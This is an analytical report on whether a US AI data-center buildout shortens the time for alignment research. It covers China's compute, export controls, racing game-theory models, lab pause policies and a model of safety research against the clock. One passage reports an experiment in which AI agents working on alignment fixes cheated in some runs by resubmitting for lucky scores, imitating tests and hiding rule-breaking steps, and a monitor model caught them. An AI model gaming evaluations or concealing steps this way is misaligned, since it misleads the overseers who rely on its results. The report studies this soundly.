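In the running example, a campus brings a dangerous capability forward by 0.8 months. The United States gains 0.8 months on China only if China's progress stays the same. China could cancel the gain by building or copying faster in response.

The easiest way to check whether American programmes push other countries into building is to compare dates. A project that was under way before Stargate can't have begun as a response to it, though its sponsor may have enlarged it afterwards. Official statements are weaker evidence, because a government that wants money for data centers has a reason to mention a rival whether or not that rival influenced its plans.

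### Programmes abroad

China's main computing programme, East Data, West Computing, is older than Stargate and moves computing work from crowded eastern cities to western regions with cheaper land and power. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China already had 633 large data centers in 2023, a year into the programme, and was aiming for a national capacity of 300 exaFLOPS (300 × 10¹⁸ operations a second) in 2025. That target uses 32-bit arithmetic, so an assessor can't compare it directly with Epoch AI's H100-equivalents, which are based on 8-bit operations.

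| Date | Programme | Under way before January 2025? | Does the sponsor name the United States as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | China: East Data, West Computing | yes | no, Beijing presents it as building national competitiveness |
| October 2023 | China: Huawei's Horinger campus | yes | Epoch AI records no such reason |
| December 2024 | EU: sites for the first "AI factories", public supercomputers for AI companies | yes | no, the aim is computing for European start-ups and researchers |
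| 13 January 2025 | UK: AI Opportunities Action Plan, with zones for faster data-center approval | yes, ministers commissioned it in July 2024 | yes, as a country that Britain risks falling behind, along with China |
| 11 February 2025 | EU: InvestAI, which aims to mobilise €200 billion | in part | as a competitor in a race that the Commission's president called far from over |
| May 2025 | United Arab Emirates: 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, including a 1 GW Stargate site | not publicly | no, American companies are partners in it |
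| May 2025 | Saudi Arabia: Humain, a state-backed AI company | not publicly | no, it buys American chips |

InvestAI is the best candidate for a response to Stargate, since the European Commission announced it three weeks later. But the EU had already chosen its first AI factories, and €150 billion of the headline figure was private money. At most, Stargate made an existing European plan larger. The British government published its plan eight days before Stargate was announced, so it was worried about the lead American companies already had.

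The Gulf projects depend on American chips and therefore on American export licences, so they are closer to an overseas branch of the American buildout than to a rival one. The same is true of the sites in Britain and Norway that OpenAI paused or dropped. In the rivalry scenario, the Gulf projects matter mainly because they compete with American campuses for chips. Only China is plausibly a hostile state that might gain the strongest AI first, so its response is the one that needs an estimate.

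### What China can build

Land clearing for Huawei's campus at Horinger in Inner Mongolia began in October 2023, 15 months before the Stargate announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). The first building was running in June 2025, 20 months after clearing began, compared with 16 months at Abilene. By August 2026, three buildings were running, with about 81,000 H100-equivalents on 170 MW of computing power. Epoch AI puts this at 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data center.

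Epoch AI uses signs such as colour smears over spinning cooling fans in satellite images, and water vapour above the towers, to infer that a building is running. It also assumes that about 76 percent of the racks hold equipment, which is the reported figure for the surrounding district. If all the racks were full, the estimate would be about a third higher but still less than a tenth of the figure for Colossus 2.

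Horinger also gets much less computing capacity for its power and money than Abilene does. It uses about 2.1 kW of electricity for computing per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.81 kW at Abilene. Epoch AI's cost estimates imply about $79,000 per H100-equivalent at Horinger and $31,000 at Abilene. The gap in power use should widen, because Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents on 351 MW in early 2028, or 2.5 kW each, while the New Mexico campus should need 0.34 kW each at the end of that year.

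The cause is the supply of AI chips, which need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory beside the processor that Chinese factories make little of. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte of memory rises from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures gives Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's total compute output. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of HBM that year, its compute output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

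An American data-center buildout can provoke China to spend more without China getting much more compute for several years, because a Chinese campus can have power and buildings and still lack chips. American campuses are delayed mainly by the wait for electricity.

American export policy could relieve that shortage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* concludes that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would exceed what China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100 and more memory, so the sale would equal about 37 Horingers. It could affect the lead far more than opening a 2 GW campus a year early.

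### How far behind Chinese models are

The gap between models is much smaller than the gap between data centers. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up, because it would have no new models to learn from. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In late 2025 it estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged the best models of any kind by about three months on average.

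The proportional rule from the previous section would predict a much longer lag. A developer with one-fourteenth (7 percent) of its rival's compute that triples its stock every year needs ln(14) ÷ ln(3), or about 2.4 years, to reach the rival's present level. The rule predicts a six-month lag for a developer with 58 percent of the leader's compute.

Part of the mismatch comes from using Horinger, a single site, as the yardstick. Chinese developers also train on Nvidia chips that they bought before the rules tightened, rented abroad or obtained illegally. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. The rest probably comes from learning, since a follower can see from published research which ideas worked and skip the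 experiments that failed.

### Export controls as an experiment

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. An assessor might treat this as a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing for one group but not for a comparable group. If compute mattered a great deal, Chinese models should have fallen further behind after the controls took effect.

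Chinese developers did not fall far behind American ones after the first US chip export controls, but the comparison has several flaws. Chinese companies had stockpiled chips, and the early rules let Nvidia sell them slightly weaker versions, so developers felt the shortage only gradually. OpenAI also released ChatGPT less than two months after the controls began, which led companies in both countries to invest heavily in language models.

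*U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) compares the gap between China and the United States before and after major American measures, and then compares that change for language models with the change for other kinds of AI. This can remove some of this noise, because a boom that lifted language models equally in both countries would cancel out, but it can't remove the effect of a boom that was stronger in China for reasons unrelated to those measures.

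The controls may also have helped Chinese developers in some ways. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a wave of compute-efficient Chinese open models, and Chinese chips that have begun to run popular models and train new ones. It notes that China was developing such chips for years before the AI boom, so the controls don't fully explain this progress. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) warns that efficient open models need less compute to deploy, so China can gather industrial data from its factories even if the controls on training succeed.

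Copying is the most serious confounder. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which takes far less compute than developing the same abilities independently. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Anthropic competes with all three and supports export controls, so it has a stake in the accusation. Stealing the models themselves would have an even larger effect, and outsiders would seldom learn of it.

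Because followers can copy the leader, the lag between them makes compute look less useful than it is. The lag mostly reflects how quickly a follower can learn from the leader, not how much compute the leader needed to get there first. The AI Futures Project allows for this in its estimate that a rival now trailing by about six months would take a year to catch up if the leader stopped advancing.

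In the running example, if Chinese developers progress mostly by copying, an American model that arrives 0.8 months early brings its Chinese imitation forward by about 0.8 months too, and the American lead stays the same. If they depend entirely on their own research and chips, the lead grows by the full 0.8 months. An even split, which is a guess, adds 0.4 months to a lead of four to eight months. In all three cases the first dangerous system arrives 0.8 months sooner, which is what matters in the misalignment scenario.

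### A model of racing teams

These estimates measure time in months, but a race can also change how careful the racers are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early mathematical model of this effect that economists working on AI still cite.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can make up for low capability by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

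Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε (epsilon), its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the cut gains it ε × se/μ. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. The team stops cutting when gain and cost are equal:

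s = μ ÷ (e × n), or complete safety if this exceeds 1

More teams and more enmity both lower safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve two further cases, one where each team knows only its own capability and one where each team knows every team's capability. The table uses their formulas with μ = 1.5, so the largest possible difference in capability counts 1.5 times as much as dropping every precaution.

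| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% risk of disaster | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Information makes the race more dangerous in every row. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses just enough safety to keep the second team from gaining by cutting its own:

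leader's safety = lead ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

A close race therefore produces a reckless winner. Adding teams raises the risk, with one exception. When capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, more teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that was reckless.

This last formula supports the case for a buildout more than the model's reputation suggests. If a programme widens the leader's advantage, the leader takes more care. If it speeds up the leading country's developers equally, neither the gap between them nor the risk changes. If it helps the second-placed company catch up, the race gets more dangerous.

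Several of the model's assumptions fit the American and Chinese programmes badly. It assumes that teams choose their level of safety once, but real developers release new AI systems every few months and can react to each other. It also assumes that the first team to build the AI wins everything, whereas a real developer six months behind still sells its systems and can cause an accident. The model draws every team's capability from the same range, although American developers have far more chips than Chinese ones. It treats safety work as something that only slows a team down, but some safety research needs the most capable AI systems.

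Assuming that only the winner's precautions matter leaves out the risk from the country that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) had people play a race in which the unsafe option was faster. It found that players who were behind chose that option more often, and that players also reacted to what their opponent had just done. Volunteers in a game are very different from the Chinese government, but if the pattern holds for states, a larger American lead could make the United States more careful and China less so.

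### Racing models from 2026

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, adding firms raises both total speed and the chance that the AI, once built, causes a catastrophe. Giving each firm more resources, as a buildout could, always brings the AI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below a critical value.

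Below that number, each firm can expect to gain on average from reaching the goal, and richer firms can afford both more safety and more speed. Above it, firms race even though they expect the result to be bad for them. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Compute subsidies might therefore reduce the danger in a market with few developers and increase it in a crowded one. Nobody has measured the critical number. The model also describes firms, so applying it to countries requires assuming that a government cares about the outcome roughly as a company cares about profit.

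In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change their speed at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm is above it. The firms can race or pace. When they pace, a leader stops at some distance above the threshold and waits until safety research or its rival catches up.

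From a tie at the threshold, two firms do at least as well by pacing together as by racing when

effective hazard ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, α (alpha) is how much a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β (beta) is how much it shrinks with its rival's. If g is 0.5 and net profit growth (α − β) is 20 percent a year at full speed, joint pacing benefits both firms once the risk of disaster reaches about 10 percent a year. Each firm must also resist the temptation to get ahead while the other waits. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms can only settle on racing when the risk is low. At middling levels of risk, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, and at high levels racing cannot.

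If firms can hide their newest models for a while, pacing is harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues find instead that information increases the danger. The results differ because players in their older model learn how close the race is and then choose once, whereas here they can see a rival slow down and slow down in return.

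Even then, being better able to see whether a rival has stopped can backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), stopping is permanent and each firm is unsure whether its rival is a type that never stops. Both firms race until disaster when trust is low, but may stop at once or never when trust is moderate. At moderate trust, speeding up detection at first makes matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped. It helps only once detection is fast enough to make waiting pointless.

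Fudenberg and Koh think both models might apply to the United States and China. Trust between the two countries is low, and satellite images can show how many buildings there are but not which AI models run inside them. Government programmes that add hardened military data centers, as the administration's plan recommends, would make the newest capabilities harder to see.

### Whether anyone would spend a lead

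Supporters of a buildout can accept all of this and still argue that a lead gives a country time for safety work. With an eight-month lead, a country can stop for six months and still be first, which it couldn't do with a one-month lead. Armstrong's formula and the pacing behaviour in Fudenberg and Koh's model both include a leader that slows down in roughly this way.

Gan offers a way to estimate how much those months could reduce the danger. In his scenario, which rests on the AI Futures Project's judgments, a developer that put all of its compute into safety research would halve the danger of its models every 2.9 months. A lead of four to eight months would then cut the danger by a factor of between about 2.6 and 6.8, if the leader used the whole lead this way. That is well short of the 57-fold cut required by Gan's strict safety limit for the final model. Nobody has measured how productive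 safety research is, and the benefit would shrink quickly if it were less productive than the scenario assumes.

No single company can rely on the national lead to slow down, either, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with each other. A company that stopped for six months would probably lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three such companies going from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. In the model, this takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on how much compute goes to research. When only one company slows down, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

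Anthropic's behaviour is the clearest real case. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used to pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

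Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer could leave the world less safe. If others continued with weaker protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said at Davos a month earlier that he would prefer a pause if every competitor joined, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

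Critics can point out that Anthropic, one of the most safety-minded companies, withdrew its promise to stop just as its models were becoming dangerous. Supporters can reply that its new rule ties pausing to having a significant lead, which a buildout is supposed to create. But Anthropic has not said how many months count as significant, and the decision depends on its lead over American competitors. A programme that gives all the leading developers more compute would not widen that lead.

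Seven months later Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development, and other chief executives voiced support. But the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers safety controls and audits and does not limit the speed of development, as Gan notes. So far the companies have been more willing to endorse a collective slowdown than to slow down alone, as the models would predict. An assessor should therefore count extra lead as extra safety time only when a rule or contract would make the leader use it for safety.

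### Racing to superintelligence, or preventing it

The argument for a national lead is strongest, and most dangerous, when it concerns superintelligence. *Against Racing to AGI* quotes the version by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who claims that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage and that the survival of the free world is at stake. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept his premises but argue that they undermine his case for a national lead.

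They assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and put their own survival first. If so, a state that saw its rival about to win would have strong reason to attack first, since losing would let the rival decide whether it survived. The race would also raise the risk that people lose control of the AI, and the winning state would have enough power to undermine its own democracy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) makes the same points against Aschenbrenner, who seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war and that an American monopoly would not empower a dictator at home.

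Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, while in a trust dilemma each side prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. The invented payoffs below use Armstrong's scale, where winning with a safe AI is worth 1, and a disaster or a rival's victory is worth 0. If both sides hold back, the outcome is worth 0.7.

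| What the two states do | Payoff if a racer keeps control of its AI half the time | Payoff if it keeps control 90 percent of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| This state races alone | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Both race, with equal chances | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 |

A state that trusts its rival does best by holding back if it has a 50 percent chance of keeping control. If the chance is 90 percent, it races regardless, though both states would be better off if neither did. The dispute depends largely on how likely a racer is to lose control and how much each state values the world as it is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of such probabilities. A serious chance of a preventive attack makes racing alone less valuable, which strengthens Katzke and Futerman's case even for someone who thinks control is fairly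 easy.

They conclude that states can and should cooperate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models an agreement between two countries and finds that mutual restraint benefits both, while restraint by only one leaves that country exposed. The agreement lasts only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance by the other, and that time runs out faster when the countries are more alike. By this reasoning, one country's lead might help an agreement last, but fast growth in compute on either side would shorten it.

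In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence to face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centers. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the AI powers. Their strategy also calls for states to strengthen their economies and armed forces with AI, so it isn't an argument against building data centers in general.

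The two proposals agree that a dash for superintelligence would provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman treat that as a reason not to race, while Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of attack deters states from racing. The threat works only if rivals can tell a dash from ordinary business, and large campuses make that difficult. A 2 GW site that serves chatbot customers looks the same in satellite images as one that trains the next model, and its owner can switch between the two uses without new construction. Software-driven acceleration would make the judgment harder still, because a state could then make its dash on chips that its rivals had watched it install years before.

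## Estimating the time left for alignment research

The campus in the running example brings a dangerous capability forward by about 0.8 months. For the fourth estimate, an assessor has to work out how much alignment research is lost as a result. The lost research may not be proportional to the lost time, because the campus also gives researchers more chips for experiments. If they got 5 percent more done each month, they could lose 4 percent of their months and still do slightly more research in total.

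Anthropic increased both the calendar time and the staff available for safety work in one announcement on 30 November 2026. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that the company put off training its latest model by at least six weeks. It is also moving more than 100 further employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A hundred people working for six weeks add more than eleven person-years of work, which the delay alone would not have provided.

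Some of that work is not alignment research. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems and set up restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. Dario Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. Though short, the delay is an exception to the pattern in which companies endorse a collective slowdown but don't slow down alone.

### What alignment research needs

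Alignment research needs people, compute and capable models to study. A data center supplies compute directly and capable models indirectly, but it doesn't supply researchers.

Few people have worked on AI safety. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reports a Georgetown University estimate that safety made up 2 percent of all AI research. Between 2017 and 2021, it made up 5 percent of papers by American authors and 1 percent of papers by Chinese authors. These figures are rough because the study used a broad definition of safety that includes bias and missed work that companies never published. The number of safety papers more than quadrupled between 2017 and 2022, so the field can grow quickly, but from a small base.

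Researchers may need capable models because they can't learn much about catching deception from a model too weak to deceive its testers. Stronger models can also do some of the research.

Critics of a faster buildout reply that this argument concerns the order of events and has little to do with their speed. Researchers need a strong model and then enough time to work with it before the next one arrives. Many plans for aligning superintelligence depend on research that has not yet succeeded, or on using today's systems to help align their successors, and both take time.

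Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes here for himself, accepts that automated research could help a great deal because human alignment researchers are "too scarce and slow". He adds that even if AI systems did nearly all of the work, the time they had to do it would still matter.

### The share of compute that safety gets

OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety. In July 2023 it set up a team to work on aligning superintelligence and promised the team 20 percent of the compute the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised amount.

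Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the promised compute would have become a smaller share of its total, because the promise covered a fixed stock of chips. At the 2.2-fold yearly growth that Epoch AI found for OpenAI, 20 percent of its mid-2023 compute is about 2 percent of its mid-2026 compute. An assessor should therefore ask whether a pledge applies only to today's chips or to all future ones as well.

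Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers only that week, before the company moved the additional staff. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers regularly disclose how they divide their compute, how much of their research AI performs, and how well people oversee the AI's actions.

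If research takes about half of a developer's compute, as Epoch AI estimates for OpenAI, then giving safety 6 percent of research compute means giving it 3 percent of the total. In the running example, the programme adds 1 GW for a year. Safety would get 30 MW of it, enough for about 10,000 chips of the kind at Abilene, while other research would get 470 MW. The programme therefore adds far more compute to the research that shortens the time left for alignment than to safety research. Alignment researchers could still benefit overall, since 10,000 chips could matter a lot to a small field.

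The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) calls for a much larger share. It asks developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety once models reach 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and it puts GPT-6 Astra at 169. The 25 percent is based on nuclear plants, where a lower-bound estimate puts safety at 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. The analogy shows roughly what another dangerous industry spends on safety, but not how much safer AI would be if developers used a quarter of their compute for it.

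### Automated alignment researchers

The best recent evidence on how fast safety work can go comes from an August 2026 experiment by a team that includes Anthropic staff and an Anthropic fellow. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests.

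For each behaviour, four agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about half an hour on a single Nvidia H200 chip. A separate program scored the outcome, and the agents shared their code and scores to build on each other's work.

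The score measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour. Chen and colleagues combined three to five tests with a geometric mean, which multiplies the results together, so a method that failed one test scored zero overall. They rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions. They also kept one test hidden from the agents, to check that the model had really changed, not just learned the visible tests.

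The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden test for all ten behaviours. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held in longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. On the seven behaviours for which they had human ideas, the best automated method beat the best human one after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. An agent cost about $4 an hour in computing, compared with $150 an hour for a researcher. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

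The comparison favours the agents because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and treat the result as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people then refine those methods.

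A monitor also caught agents cheating in 2.4 percent of 1,601 runs, which Chen and colleagues excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method to get a lucky score, some built training data to imitate the test, and some concealed a step that broke the rules. The monitor was itself a copy of Claude Opus 4.8, and the rate doesn't include any cheating it missed.

This experiment needed very few chips. Training with about 150 methods for half an hour each takes about 75 chip-hours for one behaviour, and running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000 at the quoted rate. An extra 10,000 chips would help little at this scale. The scarce input was a model as capable as Claude Opus 4.8, which supports the view that stronger models help safety research. Work on larger models takes more computing, and Chen and colleagues also ran agents for a week each on models with 32 billion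 and 72 billion parameters.

The result covers the part of alignment that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues chose these behaviours because public tests for them exist. Harder problems, they note, include supervising a system more capable than its supervisors and finding information that a model has learned but doesn't reveal. Agents have no test for whether they have solved these problems, and people may not notice their mistakes. Chen and colleagues cite Bowkis and colleagues, who argue that automated research can be dangerous in such cases. Cheap agents could therefore finish the measurable work in weeks, while the rest would take as long as before.

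### A model of safety research against the clock

To estimate how much a given number of months would improve safety, an assessor needs to know how much a month of research reduces risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan) has no measured value for this, so it works out what would follow from different values.

Like Gan's model of three racing companies, this model covers the final stage from automated coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts. A developer moving at full speed gives 45 percent of its compute to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Safety therefore gets 9 percent of research compute (5/55), a larger share than Anthropic's July figure implies.

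The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, and the danger comes from two sources. A developer that holds a dangerous model runs a risk every month, however little it changes the model. Gan calls this state hazard. A developer that trains a stronger model also runs a risk with each advance, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Gan calls this step hazard, and it depends on how far capability moves and not on how fast. In symbols:

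danger per month = (h + k × speed of advance) × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard of the current model, k is the step hazard for each unit of capability gained, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the danger. Safety knowledge is a stock because a method that researchers discover now protects every later model. By itself, slowing down adds months of state hazard without reducing the total step hazard, so it lowers the overall danger only if researchers add enough to S in the meantime.

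Gan also assumes diminishing returns to safety compute. Half of the usual learning needs no dedicated compute, because developers learn from watching their models in use, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of the chips. Moving every chip to safety multiplies that share by 20 but makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

The starting figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the stretch takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. Gan then limits danger to 0.0492 a month across three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, which makes catastrophe 94 percent likely within one month.

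2.82 ÷ 0.0492 ≈ 57

A lead of four to eight months could not deliver this 57-fold cut, which takes about 5.8 halvings. At 2.9 months per halving, with all compute in safety, the work would take at least 17.2 months. Gan allows 30 months in total, the 18 at full speed plus the year a rival would need to catch up. If safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could meet both the danger limit and the deadline.

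Gan proposes a policy called learn-then-replay. The developer uses all its compute for safety for a year, then develops AI along its original path, a year late, while still using all its spare compute for safety. The risk of catastrophe falls to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and to 8 percent if it is 69 percent as productive, the lowest level at which the policy stays within the limits. Customers would get no service for 30 months, a loss Gan values at 13 percent of five years' service. A version with 7.5 months of learning reduces this loss to 4.1 percent but leaves a risk of about 8 percent at the assumed productivity.

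All of these percentages rest on judgment. The AI Futures Project judged that a regime of outside safety assessors would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated that regime as a year's pause at the start and inferred a productivity of 8.3 percent of later danger removed per month. Gan also cites much lower estimates of the danger. One group of forecasters gave misaligned AI a 25 percent chance of taking over by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers had medians of 5 to 10 percent. Starting from a lower risk doesn't change the productivity needed, but only because Gan lowers the danger limit in proportion.

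The model is more useful for testing arguments than for predicting risk. One argument it can test is that safety research should wait for stronger AI models. Gan compares 12-month pauses that start at different dates and move research compute to safety. Under the model's standard assumptions, pausing immediately is best and cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. Pausing immediately is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period.

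Delaying the pause lowers the risk only if half of the early knowledge also stops applying to later AI systems. Even under these assumptions, which favour waiting, the best pause starts in month 9 and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The model starts from an AI system that already automates software engineering, so it can't show whether today's systems are strong enough to be worth studying.

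### What slower compute growth would buy

A government can affect the growth of compute more easily than a developer's choice of research. Gan takes that growth as given, at fourfold a year, but the same equations show what would happen if it changed. Capability advances at the speed

speed of advance = φ(F) × (research compute)^½

where F is the current level of capability. The factor φ (phi) rises tenfold over the stretch, because stronger models speed up the research that produces their successors. The exponent of one half means that a developer with four times the research compute advances twice as fast.

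Since φ depends only on capability, the developer always needs the same total of "square-root compute" to finish, however quickly its chips arrive. Suppose it starts with 1 unit of compute, which grows g-fold a year. The square root then grows at a monthly rate c = ln(g) ÷ 24, and the total after T months is:

(e^(cT) − 1) ÷ c

For fourfold growth over 18 months, c is 0.0578 and the total is 31.7. With twofold growth, c is 0.0289 and the developer reaches the same total after 22.5 months. With no growth, the developer adds 1 each month and takes 31.7 months.

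The table adds the risk of catastrophe, calculated from Gan's equations with the safety share left at 5 percent. All three cases start with the same compute.

| Growth of compute | Length of the final stretch | Time gained | Risk of catastrophe in Gan's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold a year | 18 months | none | 75 percent |
| Twofold a year | 22.5 months | 4.5 months | 71 percent |
| No growth | 31.7 months | 13.7 months | 63 percent |

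Freezing compute would give alignment researchers 76 percent more time but reduce the risk by only 12 percentage points. The extra learning would make the final model 69 percent less dangerous per month, but the developer would also spend longer with every dangerous model on the way, especially near the end, where it would advance at about a third of its full speed. A 12-month pause at the start, with the same safety share and no growth in compute during the pause, would leave the risk at 40 percent. The pause would reduce the risk more than the freeze, despite giving researchers less time, because the extra time would come while the models are still fairly safe.

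Extra time can increase the danger if it comes late. In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months of the period. From about month 16, waiting another month with the usual safety effort adds more danger than it removes.

The lengths depend heavily on the exponent, which Gan chose as an illustration. With no growth in compute, the stretch would take 60.6 months if research speed rose in direct proportion to compute (an exponent of 1), and 23.6 months with an exponent of one quarter. In Gan's equation, a fall from fourfold to 2.5-fold growth lengthens the stretch by only 2.8 months, compared with the ten months calculated earlier under the proportional rule. The delay is shorter because research speed in Gan's equation depends on the amount of compute, which keeps rising, while the proportional rule ties progress to the growth rate.

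### The running example in the model

In the running example, the campus adds 10 percent to a developer's compute for 12 months. If those are the first 12 months of Gan's stretch, the developer finishes about 0.3 months, or nine days, early. This is less than the 0.8 months estimated earlier because the developer has nearly eight times its starting compute by the end. It works much faster by then, so the extra research it did early saves little time.

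The developer loses less safety research if extra chips speed up that research. In Gan's main version they don't, because learning depends on safety's *share* of compute, so alignment researchers lose the full 0.3 months, about 1.7 percent of their total.

Gan also tests a version in which half of safety learning rises with the square root of the *amount* of safety compute. The campus then speeds up that half and capability research by the same factor, so at any given level of capability the developer has done as much compute-driven safety work as it would have without the campus. It loses only the learning that takes time, such as watching models in use, so the loss is half of the 0.3 months.

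On these assumptions, an early campus never adds safety work if the developer divides the compute as usual. It would add some only if extra chips helped safety research more than capability research, or if the developer gave safety a larger share. In the main version, raising safety's share from 5 to about 5.35 percent for the whole period, using compute that would otherwise serve customers, would make up for all of the lost learning. By this arithmetic, a single campus matters much less to alignment research than how the owner uses the rest of its chips.

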